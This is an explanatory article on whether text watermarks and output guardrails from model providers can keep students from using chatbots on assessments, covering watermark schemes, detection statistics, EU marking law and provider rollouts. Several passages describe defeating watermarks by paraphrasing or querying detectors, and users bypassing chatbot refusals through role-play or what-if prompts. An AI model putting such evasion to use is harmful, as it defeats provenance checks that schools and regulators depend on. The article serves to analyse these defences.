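# Can watermarks and output guardrails stop students from using language models to complete assessments?

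## What would a model provider have to do to stop students using its model on an assessment?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer questions in fluent prose and write code for programming tasks. Such programs existed for years before most people had heard of them, but OpenAI made one available to anyone with a web browser, including students, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Model providers are the companies that train these models and offer them to the public, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

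A provider can interfere with students' use of its model for graded work in two ways. It can watermark the text by putting a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which readers do not notice but software can recognise with a secret key. Or it can add an output guardrail, meaning any measure that limits what the model will produce, so that a student who asks for an essay does not get one. Much of the difficulty arises because only providers can take these measures, while the education side is responsible for keeping assessment sound. In England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, expects the organisations that award qualifications to take "all reasonable steps" against malpractice, and its *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) applies that rule to students' use of AI.

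### How a language model writes

A model writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step it computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, using all the text so far, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual formula for the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", sets how widely the probability spreads. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A 500-word essay takes roughly 670 such draws.

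Because of the random draw, the same question yields a different essay each time. The same input would give the same text only if the draw started from the same number, called the seed, which users cannot see. Lancaster (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, text generation tools and ChatGPT*, put one question to ChatGPT repeatedly and got answers that overlapped in content but differed in phrasing and examples. Software that looks for copied sentences therefore finds little, and a student could, as Lancaster observed, produce a separate answer for every member of the class.

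Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures how much freedom there is in the draw of the next token. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, and the entropy is close to zero. After "The unconscious mind is", many continuations are plausible, so the entropy is higher. A choice among eight equally likely tokens has an entropy of three bits. A watermark works by steering the choice among tokens that would have served about equally well, so it can't work without this freedom.

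### Which assessments are exposed

An assessment is vulnerable when students complete it unsupervised, as they do with take-home essays, problem sets, programming assignments and online quizzes. According to *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), many British universities replaced exam-hall papers during the pandemic with papers that students completed at home within 24 hours, and some kept the format afterwards.

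Lancaster, a computing lecturer at Imperial College London, tested ChatGPT on a range of tasks in December 2022, within weeks of its release. It produced a 467-word psychology essay, marketing copy for a home security system, a Haskell program to draw an animation, and a six-slide presentation with a 724-word script. It also wrote a 415-word reflection on a work placement at Meta that had never taken place, so asking students to write about personal experience evidently doesn't prevent them from using a model.

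Those trials used a model that is now very old. *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, 2026) describes the current position in England. The higher education regulator produced the report with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, and published it on 11 November. Its central finding on assessment is that students can frequently use AI tools to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge the work is meant to test. Some tasks take only minutes, according to *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026), an opinion piece by the founder of a company that sells academic-integrity software.

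The research ran from June to September 2026. Goldbach, citing a BBC report, puts the sample at 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education* (McVitty, 2026) says the researchers used round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews. The finding is therefore the considered view of a few hundred staff and students, not a measure of what share of assessments a model could pass. In August, the think tank Policy Exchange found that four-fifths of institutions relied on assessments that could be "highly vulnerable" to cheating, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026). That figure counts institutions, each of which may rely on one vulnerable format or dozens. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post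 by officers of the two bodies behind the November research, reports that many courses have already made their high-stakes assessments robust, while others remain open to completion by AI.

### How many students use a model

The best series of figures comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank that has polled undergraduates every year since ChatGPT became common. Its newest survey, by Stephenson and Armstrong, was conducted in December 2025 and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) and *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) report the earlier rounds.

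| UK undergraduates | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number polled | 1,250 | 1,041 | 1,054 |
| Have used generative AI for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Have put generated text into assessed work after editing it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Have put generated text into assessed work directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |

The 94% is not a rate of cheating, since many universities permit or even require some use of AI. The most common uses are having a concept explained (61%) and summarising an article (49%). The last two rows are closer to what watermarks and guardrails are meant to stop, but they can't be added together because they overlap: respondents could tick several answers. The question also covered anything students had *ever* done, so the 12% may have done it once or every week. The true share could well be higher, because people tend to under-report conduct that might get them into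 trouble.

The OIA, the student complaints body for England and Wales, acknowledges in its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* that its data cannot show whether some use of AI is going undetected. All these figures describe British universities, and those for secondary schools or other countries may differ.

### Preventing, detecting and deterring

"Stopping" students can mean different things, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for the others. A guardrail aims to prevent students from getting the answer from the model at all. A watermark instead helps the school detect AI use after submission. Many schools already try to do this with AI-text classifiers, programs that guess from style alone whether a machine wrote a text, but the Office for Students concludes that detection tools do not identify AI use consistently or reliably. Watermarks appeal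 to people who accept that conclusion, because a watermark detector searches for a pattern that the provider deliberately put in the text.

Deterrence means that the student could do it, and might get away with it, but decides against it. A simple way to set this out is to compare the gain from cheating with the expected penalty. Let c be the chance of punishment that a student expects after cheating, and h the chance that the same student expects after working honestly. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

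(c − h) × penalty > gain.

Both chances are students' beliefs, so a detector can deter cheating even if it doesn't work well. A higher h weakens the deterrent, because honest work then gives students less protection from accusation.

In the newest round of HEPI's survey, 42% of students named the risk of being accused of cheating as a reason to use AI less, down from 53% a year before, and 21% named bans or discouragement by their institution, down from 31%. Many students are plainly afraid of being accused, though this fear has declined while AI use has risen. The question also covered AI use in general, including uses that no rule forbids. Some of the students who worry haven't cheated. One told Stephenson and Armstrong of "constant worry" about detectors despite never having used AI to write an assignment, and another described avoiding certain words in essays.

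Opinion is divided on whether detection deters students. Lancaster wrote that detection is "never a solution" but can discourage intentional breaches. McVitty, summing up the November research, calls reliance on detection a dead end both for deterrence and for dealing with cases afterwards. The survey fits a position between the two. Students consider the risk of being accused, but most still use the tools.

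### What a watermark needs

Lancaster's paper is an early proposal for watermarking in academic integrity research. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had described a watermark for ChatGPT in a 2022 lecture, and Lancaster turned the idea into an example that a teacher could follow by hand. In the example, the provider checks every fifth word of a finished text and, where a synonym fits, substitutes the one determined by a secret seed and the four preceding words. The detector moves through the submitted text one word at a time, predicts each fifth word from the preceding four, and counts how often the prediction is right.

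On a 51-word passage about robots, this procedure changed six words ("tasks" became "jobs", "gather" became "collect"), and the detector would score at least ten matches in 47 attempts. Four of the ten are words like "of" and "the", which had no substitute and which a human author would probably have written too, so the only evidence is the six changed words. One of those changes also spoiled its sentence, which now says the robots "learn and change to new situations". Working watermarks are much less clumsy because they influence the choice of tokens as the model writes, but the example shows why short or predictable text is hard to watermark.

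Lancaster found watermarking promising but advised universities not to rely on it. The reasons had less to do with the statistics than with how watermarking would work in practice, and they suggest several conditions a model provider would have to meet.

A watermark only helps if the student uses a model that adds one. A provider can watermark the output of its own models, ideally however people access them, including through the API that other companies use to build apps. But it can't control whether other providers watermark theirs.

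Next, the mark has to remain in the text until submission. A student who knew of Lancaster's scheme could defeat it by changing every fifth word, and paraphrasing software can rewrite the whole text. The submission must also contain marked text in the first place. A multiple-choice answer such as "C" is too short to hold a pattern, and a student who has the model explain the topic and plan the argument, then writes the essay unaided, submits no marked text.

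Schools have to be able to run the detector. Lancaster expected the provider to sell access, which schools might not have the budget for, and also saw a problem with who else might get it. Students who can query the detector can edit their work until it is no longer flagged, and others could sell them that service. A provider must therefore give thousands of schools access without letting their students have it.

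The detector's result then has to count as evidence. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, vivas (oral examinations) and admissions. These procedures would have to accept a detector's output as evidence, and a panel would want to know the detector's false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts that it wrongly flags. Even if a match is certain, it proves only that a model produced the words. Whether the student broke a rule depends on what the assignment allowed, and the Office for Students reports that students are often unclear about that.

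The school needs all four conditions to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones hold, the school gets usable evidence in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases. The 80% is only an illustration, but each condition limits the overall rate. For example, if half of the students who cheat use an unmarked model, the overall rate cannot exceed one half, however good the detector is.

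The fifth condition, needed for deterrence, is that students expect all this to happen. A watermark may catch students who have never heard of it, but it will not discourage them from using the model in the first place.

### What a guardrail needs

A provider can train its model to refuse certain requests. It can also add a content filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them, or change the product around the model, for instance with a setting that gives hints instead of solutions. In each case, the guardrail has to recognise assessed work, the model has to decline it, and the student must have no substitute available.

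It is hard to recognize a request that comes from an assessment because it usually looks innocent. Lancaster's essay prompt, for example, was to discuss the unconscious mind with examples from psychology. A student might type that, but so might a lecturer drafting a model answer or someone curious about the subject. A guardrail strict enough to block the essay would also turn away many of the 61% of students who want a concept explained.

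The model would also have to keep declining when students try to get round its refusals. Lancaster noted that users of the first ChatGPT were already bypassing its safeguards by asking it to play a role or by posing what-if scenarios.

No single provider has much control over the last condition. A student refused by one chatbot can open another. Students can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and some of these are unfiltered, meaning they were released or altered so that they do not refuse. A student who is refused knows at once to look elsewhere, though some will decide that it is not worth the trouble. But a missing watermark alerts nobody, because the school's detector gives the same result for an essay from an unmarked model as for one the student wrote.

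## How does a text watermark work, and how certain can a detector be?

Lancaster's classroom example swapped words in a finished passage. Working watermarks instead influence the random draw that picks each token as the text is generated. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides them into three parts. A hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed. A sampling rule uses that seed to influence which token comes next. Later, a scoring function recomputes the seeds from the submitted text and measures how well the tokens agree with them.

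The detector therefore needs the text and the key, but not the student's prompt or the model. It can also check a single paragraph from the middle of an essay, because each seed depends only on a few neighbouring tokens. The designs differ mainly in the sampling rule.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule that works like this at every step:

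1. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A hash of the key and the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws.

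Adding δ multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If two words each have a 50% chance and only one is green, the green word's chance rises to 88%. But if the red word starts at 99% and the green one at 1%, the green word's chance rises only to 7%. The boost therefore changes the text mostly where more than one word was likely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether. It is easier to detect but damages the writing, because a word the text needs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", may be on the red list.

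The lists change with the preceding text, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next, and a reader sees no favourite vocabulary. Someone writing without the key will land on green tokens about a fraction γ of the time. The detector counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations in that count. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (November 2026) still uses this formula as the standard green-list score.

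### Why the same proportion can mean so little or so much

In this example, the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), and 40% of the tokens in each of two texts are green.

| | 50 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 38 | 300 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 12.5 | 100 |
| Green tokens found | 20 | 160 |
| Standard deviation | 3.06 | 8.66 |
| z | 2.4 | 6.9 |
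| Chance of at least this many without a watermark | 1.4% | about 3 in 100 billion |

If a school used the short text's score as its cut-off, it would wrongly flag about 140 of every 10,000 honest texts of that length. If it used the long text's score, it would expect one false alarm in roughly 30 billion. Both texts have the same proportion of green tokens, but the surplus grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of T. A text that is 40% green needs about 134 tokens, or 100 words, to reach z = 4.

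Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a cut-off of z > 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With γ at 0.25, a 50-token answer would need at least 25 green tokens to pass it, and a 400-token answer at least 135. The detector would not flag the short text in the table. A cut-off high enough to keep false positives this rare also makes the detector miss many short watermarked answers.

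Converting z to a false positive rate assumes that the counts follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that the green count in unwatermarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads when a biased coin is tossed repeatedly. The last row of the table uses that distribution. The bell curve would have given 0.7% for the short text, half the correct figure. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that z-scores produce more false positives than expected, and recommends the binomial test instead. A factor of two could matter to a student accused over a short answer. At 400 tokens the error is proportionally larger, but the chance of a false positive is negligible either way.

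In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small model even at the time, continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each, with γ set to 0.5 this time. With δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages at z > 4. A weaker boost, δ = 1, reduced that to 76.7%, and a stronger one, δ = 5, raised it to 99.6% but degraded the text more.

### Aaronson's rule: the same odds, a different source of chance

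A green list slightly changes what the model writes. In the 99-to-1 example, the unlikely word's probability rises from 1% to 7% when only that word is green, but falls by less than one percentage point when only that word is red. On average across many lists, unlikely words therefore appear more often than they would without the watermark.

The method from Aaronson's 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, avoids this. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the random numbers used in the draw with pseudorandom ones, which look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the source from the list of moves afterwards.

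The exact rule appears in AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Aaronson. For each candidate token, a keyed function turns the preceding tokens and the candidate into a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the candidate's probability, the software picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p).

Suppose the model is completing "The results were" and gives "clear" a probability of 0.6, "mixed" 0.3 and "odd" 0.1. The key produces r = 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, respectively. The three values are 0.50^(1/0.6) = 0.31, 0.80^(1/0.3) = 0.48 and 0.90^(1/0.1) = 0.35, so the software writes "mixed", which has the highest value. "Odd" had the highest r, but a token with a probability of 0.1 needs an r very close to 1 to be chosen.

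A short calculation shows why the odds stay the same. To someone without the key, each r looks uniformly random, so the chance that r^(1/p) falls below some value x is x^p. Multiply this over all the other tokens, whose probabilities add up to 1 − p, and the chance that they all fall below x is x^(1−p). The chance that our token wins is therefore

∫ p·x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = ∫ p dx = p,

with x running from 0 to 1. "Clear" still wins 60% of the time over many different contexts.

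The detector has neither the prompt nor the model, so it can't compute the probabilities, but it can recompute r for every token in the text. It adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which is large when r is close to 1. In text written without the key, each token contributes 1 on average, and the total for T tokens has a standard deviation of √T. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen one contributes 1.5 on average, because its r is the larger of two random numbers. With eight equally likely tokens, the average is 2.7. A token with a probability of 100% is chosen whatever its r is, so it also contributes 1 on average.

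Aaronson and the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that "a few hundred tokens" seemed enough for a reasonable signal.

### SynthID-Text: choosing a word by tournament

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single comparison with a knockout tournament. Their scheme, SynthID-Text, watermarks text from Google's Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

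In a small tournament with three rounds, the software first draws eight candidates from the model's own distribution, so a likely word enters several times. The key and the last four tokens then give every word three scores of 0 or 1, one per round. Suppose the sentence again begins "The results were" and the draw comes out as follows:

| Candidate | Times drawn | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
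|---|---|---|---|---|
| striking | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| surprising | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| clear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| odd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The software pairs the candidates at random. The higher score wins each pairing, and a coin toss settles ties. In round 1, "surprising" beats "striking", "clear" beats "striking", "striking" is paired with another copy of itself, and "surprising" beats "odd". In round 2, "clear" beats "surprising" and "striking" beats the other "surprising". In round 3, "striking" scores 1 and "clear" scores 0, so the model writes "striking".

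"Striking" has scores of 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. The detector averages the scores across every token and round of a submitted text. Ordinary writing should average close to 0.5, since each score is in effect a coin toss, and watermarked writing should average somewhat higher.

The tournament can favour some words without changing the overall odds, as a single round with two equally likely words shows. If one word scores 1 and the other 0, the lower-scoring word wins only when both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher-scoring word's chance therefore rises from 50% to 75%. In another context the scores are just as likely to be reversed, so each word's chance averages out to 50%.

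Dathathri and colleagues generally ran 30 rounds rather than three. More rounds give more evidence per token, but each one leaves less choice among tokens, so later rounds add less evidence. Drawing the candidates one by one would require 2^30, or about a billion, candidates for each token. A vectorised version does the equivalent calculation on the list of probabilities, and in their test it slowed a small model by 0.57%.

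The guarantee about averages fails when the same few tokens recur, because they produce the same seed and the same bias each time. This repeated bias can make the text loop. SynthID-Text therefore switches the watermark off for any four-token context it has already used in the response. The scheme can also use more than two competitors per match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's odds.

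### Leaving something to chance

As a side effect, Aaronson's rule can give two students who type the same question the same essay, because the key, the prompt and the model's probabilities together determine every word choice. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text also makes repeated answers more alike, though it offers a better balance between variety and detectability.

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits how much of the model's randomness the key controls. In an interview with 樊 (2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*), textGrain's first author, Li Xiang, gave the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%. The average across keys is still 50%, and the choice of word remains partly random even when the key is fixed.

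A textGrain watermark is harder to detect than one made with Aaronson's rule. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) worked out how predictable a text can become before no detector can find its watermark. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token as one minus the probability of the most likely token. In an unedited text of n tokens, under the basic settings they analyse, textGrain's mark becomes undetectable once that uncertainty shrinks faster than 1/√n, whereas a mark made with Aaronson's rule remains detectable until it shrinks faster than 1/n. These results concern very long texts and reveal little about any one essay. Aaronson's rule has this advantage only with a more sophisticated detector than Aaronson's sum, which fails at the same 1/√n boundary as textGrain's own detector. The loss comes from textGrain's particular design rather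 than from the randomness it preserves, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed another scheme that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable where textGrain is not.

### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Google tested whether a watermark changed how users rated Gemini's responses. It sent a random fraction of live queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to the same model without a watermark, then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over roughly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

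Those rates counted only responses that somebody rated, so the effective sample was smaller than 20 million. The ratings also came from every kind of conversation, so a slight loss of quality in essays could have gone unnoticed. Dathathri and colleagues ran a smaller controlled study that is closer to schoolwork. Human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions that called for an explanation, and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

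John Gruber's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) objects that such a system will "adulterate and corrupt the semantics" of the text. He is right that a watermark affects which words appear, and that near-synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. But without the watermark, a random number would have chosen among the same words, with the same odds and no more regard for meaning. The objection is stronger against green lists, which give some words better odds than the model gave them.

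### Where there is little to mark

All these rules depend on entropy, the model's freedom to choose the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of the line of code "for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]", which a person and a model would finish in almost the same way after the first few tokens. Aaronson's example is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, and Anthropic's is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. In code, the comments can carry the watermark because their wording is free, but the commands can carry very little of it.

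Kirchenbauer and colleagues made the dependence exact with a measure they call spike entropy,

S = Σ p/(1 + cp),

which sums over the vocabulary and uses a constant c set by γ and δ. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, c is about 0.76, and the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 × S. If one token has all the probability, S is 0.57 and the guaranteed share is 50%, exactly what chance would give. The news passages in their test averaged S = 0.807, which guarantees about 142 green tokens in 200. The actual average was 159.5.

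Most of the passages the detector missed were predictable text. In one, a sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format, z was only 2.4. In another, the model reproduced a footballer's quotation word for word from memory, and z was −1.1. When the researchers excluded the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all 375 that remained.

Length can make up for low entropy, but only slowly. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens his detector needs grows as

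(1/entropy²) × log(1/error rate).

An example shows where the square comes from. If 400 watermarked tokens were all choices between two equally likely words, their expected score would be 600. Unwatermarked text of that length would average 400 with a standard deviation of 20, so the watermarked score would be ten standard deviations above chance. If only one token in ten offered such a choice, the expected score would be 420, just one standard deviation above chance, and getting back to ten would take 40,000 tokens, a hundred times as many. By contrast, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length needed.

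A watermark is therefore much easier to detect in a 600-word history essay than in a page of algebra, even if the algebra is longer. OpenAI's figures for textGrain, as reported by 樊, show the same pattern. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, but did markedly worse on mathematics. Newer models may also leave less room for a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. The 98.4% from a small 2022 model is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a green list would achieve today.

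Proofreading leaves little trace for a related reason. A model asked only to correct a student's grammar copies most of the text, and each copied token is almost certain. Suppose it changes 20 tokens in a 400-token essay and 12 of the new ones are green, with γ back at 0.25. About 95 of the student's own 380 tokens are green by chance, so the total is 107 and z is 0.8. Anthropic acknowledges that a few corrections may be too few to detect. But a translation carries the watermark throughout, even if the student wrote the whole original, because the model chooses every word.

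### Watermark detectors and AI-text classifiers

An AI-text classifier has no key and instead learns from examples which features separate human writing from machine writing. Anthropic mentions frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and of the word "quietly" as signs of AI text. People can also write this way, and Goedecke pointed out in an August 2026 blog post that someone is far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce a watermark.

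Because a watermark's randomness comes from the key, the provider can calculate the false positive rate before testing any human essays. Students who have never seen the green lists will pick from them at the rate γ, however they write. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral in December 2026, describes such a detector for a watermark of Aaronson's type. The detector gives exact upper limits on the chance of a false match without calibration, and it found 91–95% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

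No formula describes how people write, so a classifier's developers have to estimate how often it wrongly flags human work by testing it on texts they know to be human. If they find no errors in 500 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim of one error in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 texts without an error, and these would have to resemble the work that the school is checking. Dathathri and colleagues warn that classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. The estimate also goes out of date. As Aaronson observed, language models are designed to predict what a person would write, so better models should make the same classifier less accurate, and its developers have to keep retraining it.

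An AI company could also store every response its model gives and search the archive for matches, which would require neither a watermark nor a classifier. Aaronson considered this too, but even a search that only returns yes or no could reveal what other people had been asking. A match would also prove nothing if people could easily produce the same text without the model, as with a list of primes.

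The calculated false-positive rate for a watermark is accurate only if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that each token provides independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay on his presidency scores the same chance match dozens of times, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. Splitting the vocabulary into lists of a fixed size also makes the colours of different tokens slightly dependent on each other, so even the binomial test is exact only if the software colours each token independently, according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*. A provider that tests a text against several keys has to require stronger evidence from each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false match.

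Providers don't always calculate the false positive rate. In the SynthID-Text experiments, Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a score that software had learned from watermarked and unwatermarked examples, and set the cut-off so that 1% of a sample of human answers scored above it. That false positive rate is measured, like a classifier's, although SynthID-Text can also use scores that permit an exact calculation. A school that receives a percentage from a detector would need to ask whether it was calculated or measured.

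## Which chatbots watermark their text now, and who can check for the mark?

OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT long before it used one. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had built the tool and was holding it back. Commenting on the report in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, the software developer Willison (2024) notes that working prototypes had existed for about two years, since around the time of Aaronson's lecture.

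The newspaper had seen internal documents about two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected technology for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The 69% figure doesn't measure how often a detector would be wrong, and some of the users who said they would use ChatGPT less would probably have stayed. Still, the risk of losing even a fraction of them gave OpenAI a reason to wait for its competitors. Willison concluded that watermarking was bad for business and also ineffective, since a determined cheat could choose among several capable models that had no watermark.

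In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. It worried that people could easily get round the mark, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*. It also worried about harming people who used ChatGPT for innocent purposes, particularly those whose first language isn't English, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. If someone drafts a report in a second language and asks ChatGPT to smooth it out, the result is watermarked, and a reader who equates the mark with cheating will wrongly conclude that the writer cheated. This differs from the complaint that AI-text classifiers misjudge non-native writers, because here the text really does carry the mark.

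In May 2024, Google announced that it would automatically watermark text from the Gemini app and website, according to Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024). But the watermark gave students little reason to leave Gemini, because their schools could not check for it.

### What European law changed

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that serve the EU with systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, under an amendment described by Conventus Law, a legal news site. The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July treat marking and detection as separate requirements, and providers must meet both.

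The article requires the technique to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. Providers may take cost and the current state of the art into account. The article sets no minimum detection rate, so a watermark that disappears when a student rewrites the text may still be lawful.

The European Commission says the rules are meant to counter deception and manipulation and to protect the "information ecosystem". They are not aimed at cheating. The duty to mark AI output applies to the provider, not the student. People and organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest, which would not normally include an essay handed to a teacher.

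Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Companies that sign can show that they comply by following its measures, while others have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. The total is a poor guide to how much student work carries a watermark, since the signatories include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and a supplier of compressed air. Schools need to know whether the few companies behind the popular chatbots have signed, and what they have done since.

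Two exemptions affect schoolwork. The first covers systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's guidelines include AI translation in this exemption, according to Revera's *Anthropic Adopts EU Practices on Labeling AI-Generated Content*. Providers may still watermark exempt text, and Claude's translations carry the watermark.

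The second exemption is in the Code, which doesn't require a watermark in text of fewer than 200 tokens, according to United Nations University. That is about 150 words, so most answers to short-answer questions and many posts on a class discussion board are exempt. The 467-word psychology essay that Lancaster got from ChatGPT would be about 620 tokens, well above the limit.

### Claude: marked everywhere

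Anthropic has the widest coverage of the large providers. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from the old Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The mark applies worldwide in the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code, the API, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There is no visible label, and users can't turn the mark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

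An essay-writing website that runs on Claude will therefore normally give its customers marked text, even if its owner doesn't want to. However, for six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control the random draw, such as the temperature.

EU law does not require Anthropic to mark answers for users in Singapore or Ohio. Anthropic said in August that it was marking text globally because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and that it would continue to evaluate different approaches. American schools could therefore lose the watermark if Anthropic finds a way to limit it by region.

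The detector is less widely available than the mark. Anthropic offers it in private preview, and organisations must apply through a form. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. Anthropic accepts civil society groups only from the EU but sets no such limit for educational organisations, so an American school may be able to apply. An individual teacher would presumably have to go through the school. Anthropic describes the detector as an API, so the school may also need someone who can connect software to it.

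The detector can only estimate whether Claude was involved. It can't identify the student, because the watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

### ChatGPT: marked in the EU

In August, OpenAI's marking efforts still focused on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. OpenAI set out its plans for text on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo (2026) describes them in detail in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

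OpenAI said it would add its textGrain watermark to text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, for "eligible" users in the EU over the following weeks. This applies to free and paid plans, but OpenAI did not explain what makes a user or a piece of text eligible. It is not making the watermark a global default for now because it wants to learn from the regional launch first. API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. An essay-writing website that runs on OpenAI's models therefore produces unmarked text unless its owner chooses otherwise, the reverse of one that runs on Claude. If the site serves the EU, its owner may have a separate duty, as a provider, to mark the text.

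It is uncertain how far the rollout has got. In a guide updated on 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, mentions the EU rollout for Codex but not for ChatGPT. The 2 December deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish, but a teacher in the EU still can't assume that every ChatGPT essay from this term carries the mark, and text from before October would not.

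OpenAI grants access to its detector case by case, to approved researchers and expert organisations. The tool reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the prompt. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) suggests that a newsroom or an affiliated research unit might qualify. A university research group might qualify on the same reasoning, but that would not give an ordinary school a way to check homework. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't list educational organisations among those that can apply.

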